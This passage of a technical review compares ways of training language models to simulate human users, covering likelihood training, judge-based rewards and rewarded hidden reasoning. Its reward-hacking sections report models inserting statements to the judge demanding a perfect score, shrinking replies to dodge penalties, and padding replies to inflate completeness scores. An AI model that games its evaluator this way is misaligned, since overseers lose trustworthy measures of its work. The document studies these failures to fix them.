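Naous and colleagues then used UserLM-8b to test GPT-4o as an assistant. They ran ten conversations for each of 65 tasks, which were either maths word problems or short Python programs. GPT-4o solved 74.6% when it also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that more realistic users expose weaknesses that don't show up with a cooperative simulator.

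The breakdown by task makes this less certain. GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 85% to 46% in maths, but only from 70% to 63% in coding. Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary, so the assistant couldn't solve a problem if the simulated user left one out. The GPT-4o user revealed 97% of the pieces, while UserLM-8b revealed only 77%. In coding, the two simulators revealed about the same share.

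Real users also leave things out, so some of the missing information may be realistic. But no real people attempted these tasks, so we can't tell whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to the truth. To get usable conversations, the researchers also had to block the end marker, reject messages of more than 25 words, stop messages from starting with "I", "You" or "Here", and regenerate exact repeats. Failures to convey the task are common enough that Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, added rewards for covering the task when they trained a successor, UserLM-2.0.

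There is better evidence that prompted simulators are too easy on assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks carried out with an AI agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too uniform, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

However, UserLM-8b predicted an assistant's success more accurately than one prompted assistant and less accurately than another. Zhou and colleagues ran the simulators on the same tasks and measured how far the agent's success with each one departed from its success with people. The error was 0.140 for UserLM-8b, 0.119 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.172 for GPT-5.1. Different groups of people had an error of 0.081 by the same measure.

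Another way to assess a simulator is to train an assistant with it and see whether people like the result. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct prompted to role-play a user, and the other was the same model after likelihood training on WildChat users' messages.

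Then 283 people compared the assistants. The assistant that had practised with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against the original, which is no better than chance. The one that had practised with the likelihood-trained simulator won 58% against the original and 57% against the other assistant. This is probably the best evidence in this section that likelihood training has practical value, because people gave the final scores and the two simulators began as the same model.

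The assistant had only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have less to learn from such practice. The researchers also varied the size of the simulator and had judges score the assistants on held-out WildChat tasks. Assistants trained with a 7B or 14B likelihood-trained simulator beat the original about 68% of the time, and those trained with a 32B one beat it 75% of the time. Using larger role-playing models made little difference.

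### What OdysSim gained from rewards

Zhou and colleagues used likelihood training only as a first stage. They also built SOUL-Index, a benchmark of 23 tasks that covers simulated chat, role-play, predicting people's choices and tracking what others believe. For each task, they trained a specialist model by reinforcement learning, starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B. The specialists wrote several replies to each training prompt, and the researchers kept the best-scoring one. Finally, they fine-tuned the likelihood-trained model on the 58,702 replies that remained after filtering. This step, called distillation, also raises the log-probability of replies, but the replies come from models instead of people.

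Zhou and colleagues list a language-model judge as the metric for eight of the tasks, including all six from Humanual, a benchmark that compares generated replies with what particular people wrote. A ninth combines a judge with a measure of diversity. The others use accuracy, correlation or agreement with human data. Averaging the published scores separately for the two main groups gives the following:

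| Tasks | Base 8B model | After likelihood training | After rewards and distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 23 | 26.9 | 41.1 | 64.6 |
| 14 without a judge | 33 | 51 | 74 |
| 8 with a judge | 17 | 23 | 48 |
| Humanual-Chat alone | 12.0 | 7.8 | 28.2 |

Likelihood training helped much more on the tasks without a judge. The second stage helped about equally on tasks with and without a judge, which is reassuring because the researchers used the same judges for training and testing (GPT-5-nano on most tasks), and a model could have learned to write replies that those judges score highly. But the researchers also trained the specialists on examples from the same or closely related benchmarks, so large gains are to be expected.

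During likelihood training, the model's perplexity on conversation improved, but its scores fell on Humanual-Chat and on Humanual's email, politics and opinion tasks. The two objectives may have conflicted as in the example with replies A, B and C, where a model that varied its replies as people do received a lower similarity reward. Sampling errors in a small model could also have lowered the scores, which don't distinguish between these explanations.

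The 8B base model's rise from 26.9 to 41.1 is also less impressive given the other models' results. The 4B base model scored 47.8 before training, far more than the 8B base model, which suggests that the 8B model was often failing to answer in the required format. Likelihood training lowered the 4B model's average to 39.4 and the instruction-tuned 8B model's from 48.3 to 43.1.

Zhou and colleagues also tried skipping the likelihood stage. Without it, the 8B base model scored 63.8, compared with 64.6 for the full recipe, and the 4B model scored 60.5 instead of 62.6. The instruction-tuned 8B model scored slightly higher without it, 66.0 against 65.7. On this benchmark, then, the 10 billion tokens of human behaviour added very little to the performance reached with rewards and distillation alone.

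#### Two kinds of reward hacking

The rewards had to be fixed before they worked this well. In one task, Sotopia, two characters negotiate or settle a conflict, and a judge scores the conversation on several aspects, including their relationship. The model learned to put statements aimed at the judge into its dialogue, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect, and did so in about 20–25% of conversations. The researchers added a second language model to detect such statements and penalized them, which cut the rate to nearly zero.

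Training led to a different kind of reward hacking on the Humanual tasks and on CoSER, where the model plays literary characters. The judge subtracted points for each mistake, so a reply with very little content was unlikely to lose many points. On Humanual, the model's replies shrank to lines like "I'm fine". The researchers replaced the error count with a general scoring rubric. For Humanual, they also added rewards for matching the length of the real reply and sharing words with it, after which the short, generic replies disappeared.

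The second repair made the reward depend on the wording of the real reply again, as log-probability does. The reward then became more reliable, even though judges appeal to researchers partly because they can ignore exact wording.

#### A test on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested their models on the 165 customer-service tasks, which are unlike anything in the models' training data. The overall score, τ-USI, averages six measures of how closely a simulator matches the people who did the same tasks. Four compare behaviour, such as what information customers volunteer and how they react to the agent. The fifth compares answers to a survey taken afterwards, and the sixth is 1 minus the error in the agent's success rate.

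| Simulator | τ-USI |
| --- | --- |
| People compared with other people | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 76.1 |
| OdysSim 8B, full recipe | 75.4 |
| OdysSim 4B, likelihood only | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct, prompted | 71.4 |
| OdysSim 8B, likelihood only | 67.1 |
| OdysSim 4B, full recipe | 66.8 |
| UserLM-8b | 62.0 |

The 8B model trained with the full recipe scored 93.2 for how it reacted to the agent, close to the 93.5 for people. But its agent success error was 0.255, which is large enough to make it a poor choice for estimating how often an agent succeeds with real customers. Both 8B models trained only on likelihood scored lower than a prompted Qwen3 assistant of the same size. At 4B, though, the likelihood-only model scored almost six points higher than the model trained with the full recipe. These uneven results make it hard to tell which training stage helps on new tasks.

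### Base models without any further training

If likelihood training moves a model towards the human distribution, pretraining should already have moved it much of the way. The seven model pairs that Kang and colleagues compared test this, because the base models, which they call "persona mixture models", had no fine-tuning. The five collections were Reddit threads, two sets of assistant chats (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets of conversations between people planning trips or making bookings (DialOp and MultiWOZ).

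The table shows the three largest pairs on Reddit. The "own text" column gives self-entropy, a model's average loss on replies it sampled itself, converted to perplexity.

| Model | Perplexity, human text | Perplexity, own text | MAUVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-24B base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-24B instruct | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B instruct | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 |
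| Qwen3-14B base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 |

The gap between the two kinds of text was widest for the Qwen assistants. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports that instruction tuning typically raises perplexity on human Reddit text by 50–100%.

The base models come closer to having the same loss on both kinds of text, but their gap runs in the opposite direction, with higher loss on their own replies than on people's. The difference was larger on WildChat, at 9.0 against 3.6 for Mistral. This fits the problem of stray words, because once sampling picks one, the rest of the reply continues from a strange beginning. Kang and colleagues describe the two figures as nearly equal, which overstates how close they are.

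MAUVE compares a collection of generated replies with a collection of human ones. It represents each reply as a vector, groups similar vectors, and checks for groups found in one collection but not the other. A score of 1 means the collections are indistinguishable by this measure. Base models above 10 billion parameters scored 0.95–0.97 on Reddit and the two datasets of assistant chats. Their instruction-tuned versions scored 0.50–0.90.

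MAUVE ignores which conversation each reply belongs to, so shuffling a model's replies between conversations wouldn't change its score. A high score therefore shows that the model produces the right mixture of replies overall, but perplexity is still needed to check that the replies fit their contexts.

The advantage of base models was weaker in goal-directed conversations. On MultiWOZ, where people book restaurants and hotels, both Qwen2.5 assistants had slightly higher MAUVE scores than their base versions. They were also closer to people in how often they asked for information, gave it or said thanks. Real customers in these dialogues are fairly predictable, so the assistants' lack of variety matters less. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, similarly found that base models are more accurate on questions that divide people, while instruction-tuned models are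 more accurate on questions where most people agree.

Instruction-tuned models still had trouble with pacing. In one trip-planning conversation, the assistant opens by asking how the user is. The human user and the base model both answer that they're fine, but the instruction-tuned model immediately asks for places with outdoor seating that take COVID precautions. Across models, instruction-tuned simulators expressed three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did. A language model labelled the preferences, so the exact ratio depends on its labels.

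#### Letting an assistant choose

Kang and colleagues use the name "tandem model" for a setup in which a base model writes candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model selects one. The selecting model must copy its choice exactly, so it can't rewrite the reply in its own style. In one version, the selecting model first plans what the user would want to say next, and in another it takes the first candidate that passes every item on a checklist.

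When Qwen3-14B chose among Mistral's candidates, the MAUVE score stayed at 0.97 on WildChat and rose from 0.67 to 0.87 on MultiWOZ. The tandem also came closer than any single model to the order in which people ask, answer and confirm things. But when Qwen3's own base model supplied the candidates on MultiWOZ, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.40. Kang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it suggests that anyone using the method should test their pair of models first.

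Choosing also reduces variety somewhat, possibly because the assistant tends to favour similar candidates. The researchers estimated how many of eight replies to the same context were effectively distinct. On WildChat, this number fell from 6.0 for Mistral alone to 5.1 for the tandem, still well above the 3.3 for Qwen3-14B writing replies itself. When the candidates came from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, the number fell to about 3 on Reddit, so choosing can't restore variety that the candidates lack.

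### Objective, data or starting point?

UserLM-8b differs from a prompted assistant in three ways. It started from a base model, it was trained on real users' messages, and its training raised the log-probability of those messages. Any of these differences could explain why it does better.

These experiments provide the least evidence about the objective, because none of them trained the same model on the same conversations with a different one. They therefore can't show that log-probability was the best way to use the data.

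The effect of the training data is clearer. As a control, Zhou and colleagues trained the 4B base model with the same objective on a general collection of questions, answers and assistant chats. This reduced perplexity on conversation from 14.08 to 12.21, whereas training on the OdysSim collection reduced it to 8.23. Measured in log-probability, the general data gave about a quarter of the improvement that OdysSim gave. When a model trained on one category of OdysSim was tested on another, its perplexity was usually 1.5 to 2.7 times that of the model trained on the tested category. The models seem to learn much more about how people behave in particular settings than about how people behave in general.

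It is harder to tell whether a base or an instruction-tuned model is the better starting point, because the prompt's format has a large effect. Naous and colleagues found that Llama3-8b-Base predicted users far worse than the instruction-tuned version (48.13 against 21.40 on WildChat, where lower is better). Kang and colleagues found the opposite with the newer Llama-3.1-8B (4.33 for the base model against 5.30 for the instruction-tuned one). They gave the base model a plain transcript with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, which resembles text likely to be in its pretraining data. They also tested only later messages, which are easier to predict than opening ones.

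A base model with no fine-tuning had the same perplexity on WildChat as UserLM-8b did after training. The two figures were measured on different messages, so they can't be used to rank the models. But they suggest that part of UserLM-8b's lead over its own base model came from learning the format and how to start a conversation, and that Naous and colleagues' table overstates how much UserLM-8b learned about people.

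A base model was a clearly better starting point for training a user model than an assistant model. On PRISM, the user model trained from the 8B assistant had a perplexity of 27.25, while the one trained from the base model had 7.42 when given the user's goal and 14.92 without it. The AI-text detector Pangram gave the base-trained model's messages an 80% probability of being human, against 57% for the assistant-trained model's. The assistant-trained model was slightly better at keeping to the user's role and goal.

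Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference between starting from a base model and starting from an instruction-tuned model of the same size. Their 8B model ended at 4.95 from the base version and 4.99 from the instruction-tuned one, even though the instruction-tuned version had started out worse. At 4B a gap remained, with the base version ending at 5.28 and the instruction-tuned one at 5.94.

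One explanation is that OdysSim's training was large and varied enough to undo the assistant's habits, and UserLM's wasn't. But the two projects also used different model families and test data, and Naous and colleagues' 27.25 is oddly high. It's a small improvement on the 36.29 the same assistant got with only a prompt, and it's worse than the 18.45 they got by starting from the 1B assistant. Something may have gone wrong in that particular training run.

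Models with similar perplexity can also behave differently. After the full OdysSim recipe, the 8B model from the base start scored 75.4 on the customer-service tasks, and the one from the instruction-tuned start scored 71.4. The instruction-tuned start did better on SOUL-Index, but only by about a point. The base model looks like the safer starting point for a simulator, but it isn't essential. In Suh and colleagues' study with real people, the simulator that produced the better assistant began as an instruction-tuned model.

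## Rewarding hidden reasoning by how well it predicts the real reply

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps them a great deal in mathematics and programming. A user simulator can do the same. If someone asks when the library shuts, it might first write that a passer-by wouldn't know the opening hours, and then reply "No idea, sorry". The other speaker sees the reply but not the reasoning, which is called a thought in this section.

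Recorded conversations contain what people said but not what they were thinking, so a simulator has no human thoughts to imitate. Gandhi and colleagues instead have the model generate thoughts, and they reward the ones that make the real reply more probable.

### Why ordinary training isn't enough

Let *x* be the conversation so far, *z* a thought and *y* the real reply. The model samples a thought with probability *p*(*z*|*x*), then gives the real reply probability *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*). The overall probability of the real reply is the average over all the thoughts the model might have written:

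*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*)

Statisticians call *z* a latent variable, because the model depends on it but the data don't record it.

Likelihood training normally uses backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. Sampling a thought interrupts this calculation, because a tiny change in the parameters shifts the probability of each word, while the sampled word either stays the same or switches to a different one. Backpropagation can therefore teach the model how to use a thought it has written, but not which thoughts to write.

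The whole sum has too many terms to compute, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible thoughts of 100 tokens. A few sampled thoughts give an unbiased estimate of *p*(*y*|*x*), but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that samples can't give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log *p*(*y*|*x*) either.

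### The lower bound and its gradient

The way around this is to train on something slightly different. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it gives

log *p*(*y*|*x*) = log E[*p*(*y*|*x*,*z*)] ≥ E[log *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*)]

where E is the average over thoughts sampled from the model. The right-hand side, *L*, is a lower bound on the log-probability of the real reply, and a single sampled thought is enough for an unbiased estimate of it.

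The parameters affect both the choice of thought and the probability of the reply, so the gradient of *L* follows from the product rule:

∇*L* = Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*) + Σ log *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*) ∇*p*(*z*|*x*)

Replacing ∇*p*(*z*|*x*) with *p*(*z*|*x*) ∇log *p*(*z*|*x*), which is equal to it, turns both sums into averages over sampled thoughts:

∇*L* = E[∇log *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*)] + E[(log *p*(*y*|*x*,*z*) − *b*) ∇log *p*(*z*|*x*)]

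The left-hand average, the reply term, trains the model to produce the real reply given the thought, exactly as SFT would if the thought were part of the conversation. The other average, the thought term, makes a thought more likely if the real reply's log-probability after it is above *b*, and less likely if it is below.

Subtracting a constant *b* doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all thoughts sum to 1, but it makes the estimate much less noisy. Gandhi and colleagues set *b* to the group's average, as in GRPO.

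Suppose the model writes one of two thoughts with equal probability. The real reply has a probability of 0.5 after one thought and 0.01 after the other. Its overall probability is 0.255, so the true log-probability is −1.37. The bound is the average of −0.69 and −4.61, which is −2.65. With that average as *b*, the helpful thought gets +1.96 and the unhelpful one gets −1.96.

The gap of 1.28 is the KL divergence between how often the model writes each thought and how likely each thought is to have come before the real reply. Here, that likelihood is 98% for the helpful thought. The gap is zero only if the real reply is equally probable after every thought.

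#### Cautious thoughts and bold ones

The gap affects what kind of thoughts the model learns to write. In the earlier example, people say A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One simulator could write thoughts that leave all three replies open, then sample a reply with those probabilities. Another could write a thought that predicts a single reply, choosing A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then give the predicted reply a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each.

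| Simulator | True log-probability | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thoughts leave the reply open | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Thoughts commit to one reply | −1.03 | −2.86 |

Both simulators produce replies A, B and C about as often as people do, but the bound is much lower for the one whose reasoning commits to a single reply. Training on the bound therefore favours thoughts that never make the real reply very improbable over confident guesses that are sometimes right.

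This is a drawback for simulation, where making a bold guess may be natural. A simulator could generate the thought that the speaker is in a bad mood, then write a reply to match, and use a different mood in the next run. Training on the bound discourages this and shifts the variety from the thoughts to the reply.

The optimal reply distribution is the same under this reward as under SFT. The bound is highest when the model gives each reply its human probability after every thought it writes. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) note in *Quiet-STaR* that thoughts give no advantage in principle to a language model that already has the right distribution. They can help a model that can't work out that distribution without intermediate steps.

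Tang and colleagues reduce the gap by sampling several thoughts and averaging the real reply's probability across them before taking the logarithm. In the two-thought example, this raises the bound from −2.65 to −2.01 with two samples and to −1.59 with four. Their method, JEPO, learned more efficiently on mathematics problems as the number of samples rose from one to eight.

### The training run

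Gandhi and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, choosing an instruction-tuned model because it kept to the required format more reliably than a base model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model reads a DailyDialog context and samples 16 outputs, each with a thought.
2. The program places the real reply after each thought and records the log-probability that the current model gives it.
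3. It clips extreme values and subtracts the group's average, which gives each thought its score.
4. It updates the model with both terms of the gradient.

The researchers found clipping useful because an occasional extreme reward could destabilize training. They sampled at temperature 1 and didn't truncate the probabilities. They didn't need a separate penalty for outputs in the wrong format, because the real reply is already improbable after a malformed thought.

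Training collapsed when the KL penalty was too strong, so Gandhi and colleagues removed it. Updating the reference model along with the trained one didn't help. Scoring each thought by how much it improved on having no thought worked less well than comparing it with the rest of its group. Rewording the instructions had a substantial effect. They say they learned this through trial and error rather than controlled comparisons, so it may not carry over to other models.

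The method needs no judge because the model being trained also calculates the reward. The model can raise that reward only by giving the real reply more probability, so the tricks that fooled Gandhi and colleagues' judge would not work. But the reward requires a recorded reply, and if the simulator continues a conversation in its own words, there is soon no real reply to score against. A judge could still rate what the simulator wrote.

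### Other ways to score a thought

The idea predates its use in dialogue. Researchers have tried several versions of the reward, mostly on mathematics, and these versions differ in what they optimize.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, aim to maximize the true log-probability instead of the bound. Its gradient weights each thought by how likely it is to have preceded the correct answer, so in the two-thought example the helpful thought would get 98% of the weight. To sample thoughts in those proportions, they store one thought for each question. In their main experiments, which treat a thought as either right or wrong, a new thought replaces the stored one whenever it leads to the right answer. In the general version, the chance of replacement is the probability the new thought gives the answer divided by the probability the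 stored one gives it, up to a maximum of 1. A thought that gives the real reply a probability of 0.01 would replace one that gives it 0.5 only 2% of the time.

Quiet-STaR applies the idea to ordinary web text. The model writes a short thought after every token. Each thought's reward is the log-probability of the next few real tokens given that thought, minus the average across thoughts. Zelikman and colleagues discard negative rewards to keep training stable, so the model learns directly only from the helpful thoughts. They also keep an ordinary likelihood loss on the text.

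In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) train a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. They reward a plan based on the percentage by which it lowers the real chapter's perplexity compared with no plan. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates the perplexity, and there is no reply term. Improvements below 0.05% earn nothing, and those of 2% or more earn the maximum. Before training, the plans made the real chapters 0.06% harder to predict on average. If thoughts about dialogue start out equally unhelpful, nearly all would score negatively against a no-thought baseline, which may be why Gandhi and colleagues did better with the group average as the baseline.

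A follow-up, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), found that the trained plans were repetitive. It subtracts from each plan's reward the amount the same plan helps predict a random chapter of another book, which penalizes advice that would suit any chapter. Dialogue could have the same problem, since a thought like "people usually keep it short" would help predict almost any reply.

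*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) trains only the thoughts, and rewards the gain in log-probability over a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't write thoughts. It also subtracts the group's average reward. The copy's score is the same for every thought in a group, so by the paper's equations the subtraction cancels it, leaving the same thought term that Gandhi and colleagues use.

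*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which uses the probability of the correct answer as the reward, rather than its logarithm. The training objective is therefore exactly the model's chance of producing that answer. If a question has only one correct answer, VeriFree gives the same update on average as checking sampled answers for an exact match, with no more noise and usually less.

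VeriFree's missing logarithm matters when many replies are possible, as they are at most points in a conversation. For any one reply, VeriFree's gradient is the gradient of the true log-probability multiplied by the reply's probability, so the model learns very little from replies to which it assigns low probability. For example, a 15-token reply with a perplexity of 3.2 has a probability of about 1 in 38 million. Without the logarithm, the objective is also the linear score described earlier, which is highest when the model says A every time.

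| Method | What it optimizes | Does it also train on the reply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Average log-probability after one thought | Yes |
| Phan and colleagues | True log-probability | No, a fixed rule reads the answer from the thought |
| JEPO | Log of the average probability over several thoughts | Yes, with adjustable weight |
| Quiet-STaR | Log-probability of the next few tokens, relative to other thoughts | Yes |
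| Gurung and Lapata | Percentage fall in perplexity compared with no plan, in steps | No |
| RLP | Gain in log-probability over no thought | No |
| VeriFree | Probability | Yes, weighted by the probability |

#### Should the model learn the reply after a bad thought?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues object to the reply term in the lower bound because it has the same weight after every thought. Suppose a model working out a sum concludes that there are 7 apples, but the correct answer is 6. The reply term still trains it to answer 6, which may teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives such a thought little weight.

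Tang and colleagues' experiments partly support this. On short-answer math problems, JEPO did best when the reply term had a weight of 0.01 or less. On long proofs it needed a weight of about 1, and removing the term made the model much worse at predicting held-out proofs. Tang and colleagues suggest that a thought about a short-answer problem usually contains the answer, while a thought about a proof only outlines it.

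Conversation is probably more like the proofs, because someone who has decided to apologize still has to choose the words. This is a reason to be cautious about the log-probability baseline that Wang and colleagues compare with their own reward, since the baseline leaves out the reply term. The baseline also divides by reply length, but this matters less because it doesn't change which thoughts in a group score higher than others.

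### When the reasoning disappears

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters. Two of the datasets have short mathematical answers, and two have mostly long answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 on one dataset of each kind, MATH (competition problems) and a collection of proofs. Accuracy is in percent, thought length in tokens, and "top answer" means always choosing the most likely token.

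| Training | MATH, top answer | MATH, sampled answer | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, thought length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Reward for correct answers | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| SFT, no thoughts | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

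On MATH, every method that used thoughts was about three times as accurate as SFT. The model trained on log-probability lost accuracy when it sampled its answers, because it kept some probability on alternatives. This is a disadvantage when only one answer is right, but a simulator should keep some probability on more than one reply.

On the proofs, the model learned nothing from the probability reward, as one would expect with such long answers. The log-probability reward worked, but only as well as SFT, and the model in effect stopped reasoning, with its thoughts shrinking from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The same happened on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and responses that is closer to conversation. Thoughts there shrank from 134 tokens to 14, and perplexity was 2.56 with or without them.

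Kwiatkowski and colleagues can explain part of this. Before training, the correct answer tended to be more probable after shorter thoughts, so the reward favored short thoughts from the start. The thoughts grew longer again on MATH but not on the tasks with long answers. Penalizing short thoughts or adding a stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning but made the predictions worse. Training the model beforehand to predict answers that follow a thought also kept the reasoning, but still did no better than SFT. One possibility they suggest is that a model writing a long answer can do the useful computation internally as it writes, so written thoughts add little.

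Tang and colleagues did beat SFT on long proofs, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so the reasoning may need a lot of computing power before it helps.

DailyDialog turns fall between the mathematical answers and the proofs in length. Gandhi and colleagues' model predicted held-out replies better than SFT did, but they don't report how long its thoughts were by the end of training. Without that, or a test of the same model with its thoughts removed, it's hard to know how much of the gain came from reasoning.

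### Does the reasoning have to resemble human thought?

The objective doesn't specify what kind of reasoning the model should use. Gandhi and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the model can learn to use whatever reasoning helps, such as taking the other person's perspective. They add that it can only learn to use kinds of reasoning it already has some capacity for.

There is reason to expect the simulator's thoughts to differ from a person's. A person's thoughts help determine what they say, so knowing them should make the reply easier to predict. But the bound discourages thoughts that commit to one reply. At its optimum, the simulator's thought would add no information about the next reply beyond what the conversation already provides. Such thoughts would read more like an observer's forecast than the speaker's own thinking.

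*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports reasoning of this kind in an experiment on gambling choices. The researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for predicting what share of people would choose each of two gambles, using the error in the predicted share rather than log-probability. The trained model compared the gambles' expected values and then discussed risk preferences and cognitive biases, as a psychologist might. Few people choosing between two gambles would think about their own cognitive biases. When the researchers replaced the human choices with those of a program that always maximized expected value, the model's reasoning changed to match.

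So the reasoning reflects the behaviour in the data, but it may not describe how people decide. The model also predicted no better than SFT without reasoning (mean squared error 0.0148 against 0.0144). Different accounts of a decision can fit the same choices equally well. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) found that adding records of people thinking aloud led an automated search to different models of their decisions, which also predicted better.

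Similar records now exist for conversations with AI assistants. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 1,058 people chat with an assistant and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. One user's request for help preparing for a trip looks routine, but the notes show that the user is an inexperienced traveller who is anxious about it. The strongest language models had trouble inferring such thoughts from the conversation. When the notes were supplied, predictions of what users did improved by 41.7% in relative terms. The notes clearly contain information that the messages don't, though people may behave differently when they have to explain themselves at every turn.

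*MIMESIS* (2026) uses these notes to train a user simulator to write the person's stated reason and then the message they sent. The paper includes the reasons because training on messages alone could suppress reasoning altogether, much as happened with the long answers in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments. The simulator can also learn thoughts that commit to a particular motive, because it is trained to reproduce them directly rather than rewarded for how well they predict the reply.

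Unhumanlike reasoning does no harm if researchers only want accurate replies. It matters if they treat the reasoning as evidence of why people say what they say, or if they want to change a simulated person's motive and see how the conversation changes.

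## Log-probability against a judge on everyday dialogues

Rewarding thoughts for predicting the real reply was one of four ways Gandhi and colleagues trained the same small model in January 2026. They trained it on a judge's scores or on log-probability, each with and without hidden reasoning. Training on log-probability made the model better at imitating people, while training on the judge's scores made it so much worse that its replies never beat a real one.

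### The judge

All four runs started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant with 3 billion parameters, and used the 76,052 examples from DailyDialog. Two runs trained on log-probability, one with SFT, which has no reasoning, and the other with the latent-variable method from the previous section. In the other two, a judge compared the model's replies with the real reply.

The judge was a second copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It scored each reply from 0 to 1 on semantic similarity (how well it captured the real reply's meaning and intent) and from 0 to 1 on information completeness (how much of the real reply's relevant information it preserved). The reward was the sum of the two scores, so the maximum was 2.

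Adding to a reply can't lower its completeness score, so a reply that contains everything the person said gets full marks even if it also contains three things they didn't say. The training set-up did little to discourage length either. A DailyDialog turn averages about 15 tokens, but the model could write up to 1,024, thoughts included, and outputs that hit this limit were ignored in training rather than penalized.

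Gandhi and colleagues originally considered four scores, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation: similarity, completeness, style and intention. To choose among them, they had people annotate 50 samples and checked how well the judges' scores agreed with the annotations. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, correlated with people's above 0.5 on similarity and completeness, but only at 0.35 on style and 0.34 on intention, even after a lot of work on the prompt. The researchers therefore kept only similarity and completeness.

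Fifty samples are too few to separate these figures with much confidence. A correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.68, and one of 0.35 has an interval of 0.08 to 0.57, so style may be no harder to judge than similarity. Dropping style also meant that the reward ignored how people talk, so this tests a judge that compares content. A judge asked whether a reply sounds human might have done better or worse.

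Claude was too expensive to use in training, so the researchers chose the small Qwen model because its scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's on 100 samples. That is weak support for the choice, because two sets of scores can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. If Qwen's scores correlate with Claude's at 0.5, and Claude's with people's at 0.5, the correlation between Qwen's scores and people's could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

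### The results

The researchers measured the log-probability of held-out real replies. They also ran a blind study in which two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones and could declare a tie.

| Training | Mean log-probability | Perplexity | Win rate against real replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −3.56 | 35 | 36.50% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 5.6 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 3.5 | 49.75% |
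| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 81 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 27,000 | 0% |

The perplexities are converted from the log-probabilities, assuming those are averages per token. Gandhi and colleagues don't say so outright, but they call the measure perplexity, and Wang and colleagues write the same reward as a per-token average. Totals for whole replies would also be implausible, since a total of −1.24 would give the model a 29% chance of producing a typical reply word for word.

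While the judge-trained models got worse on both measures, their rewards kept rising, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. A reward of 1.8 out of 2 is itself suspicious, because even someone who knew the speaker well would often guess the content of the next reply wrong.

Reasoning strengthened the effects of both training objectives. It improved predictions when the model was trained with log-probability, but with the judge it raised the judge's scores and made predictions much worse. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only if the model is trained to match what people say.

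### What the models wrote

Besides using the tricks described earlier, such as putting alternative lines in parentheses, the judge-trained models wrote very long replies, repeated details that both speakers already knew, and asked unnecessary questions. Most of these habits add content, which gives the models more chances to include something from the real reply. In the paper's examples, the model without reasoning writes a long monologue full of repetition and side issues, and the one with reasoning agrees with everything and is excessively polite.

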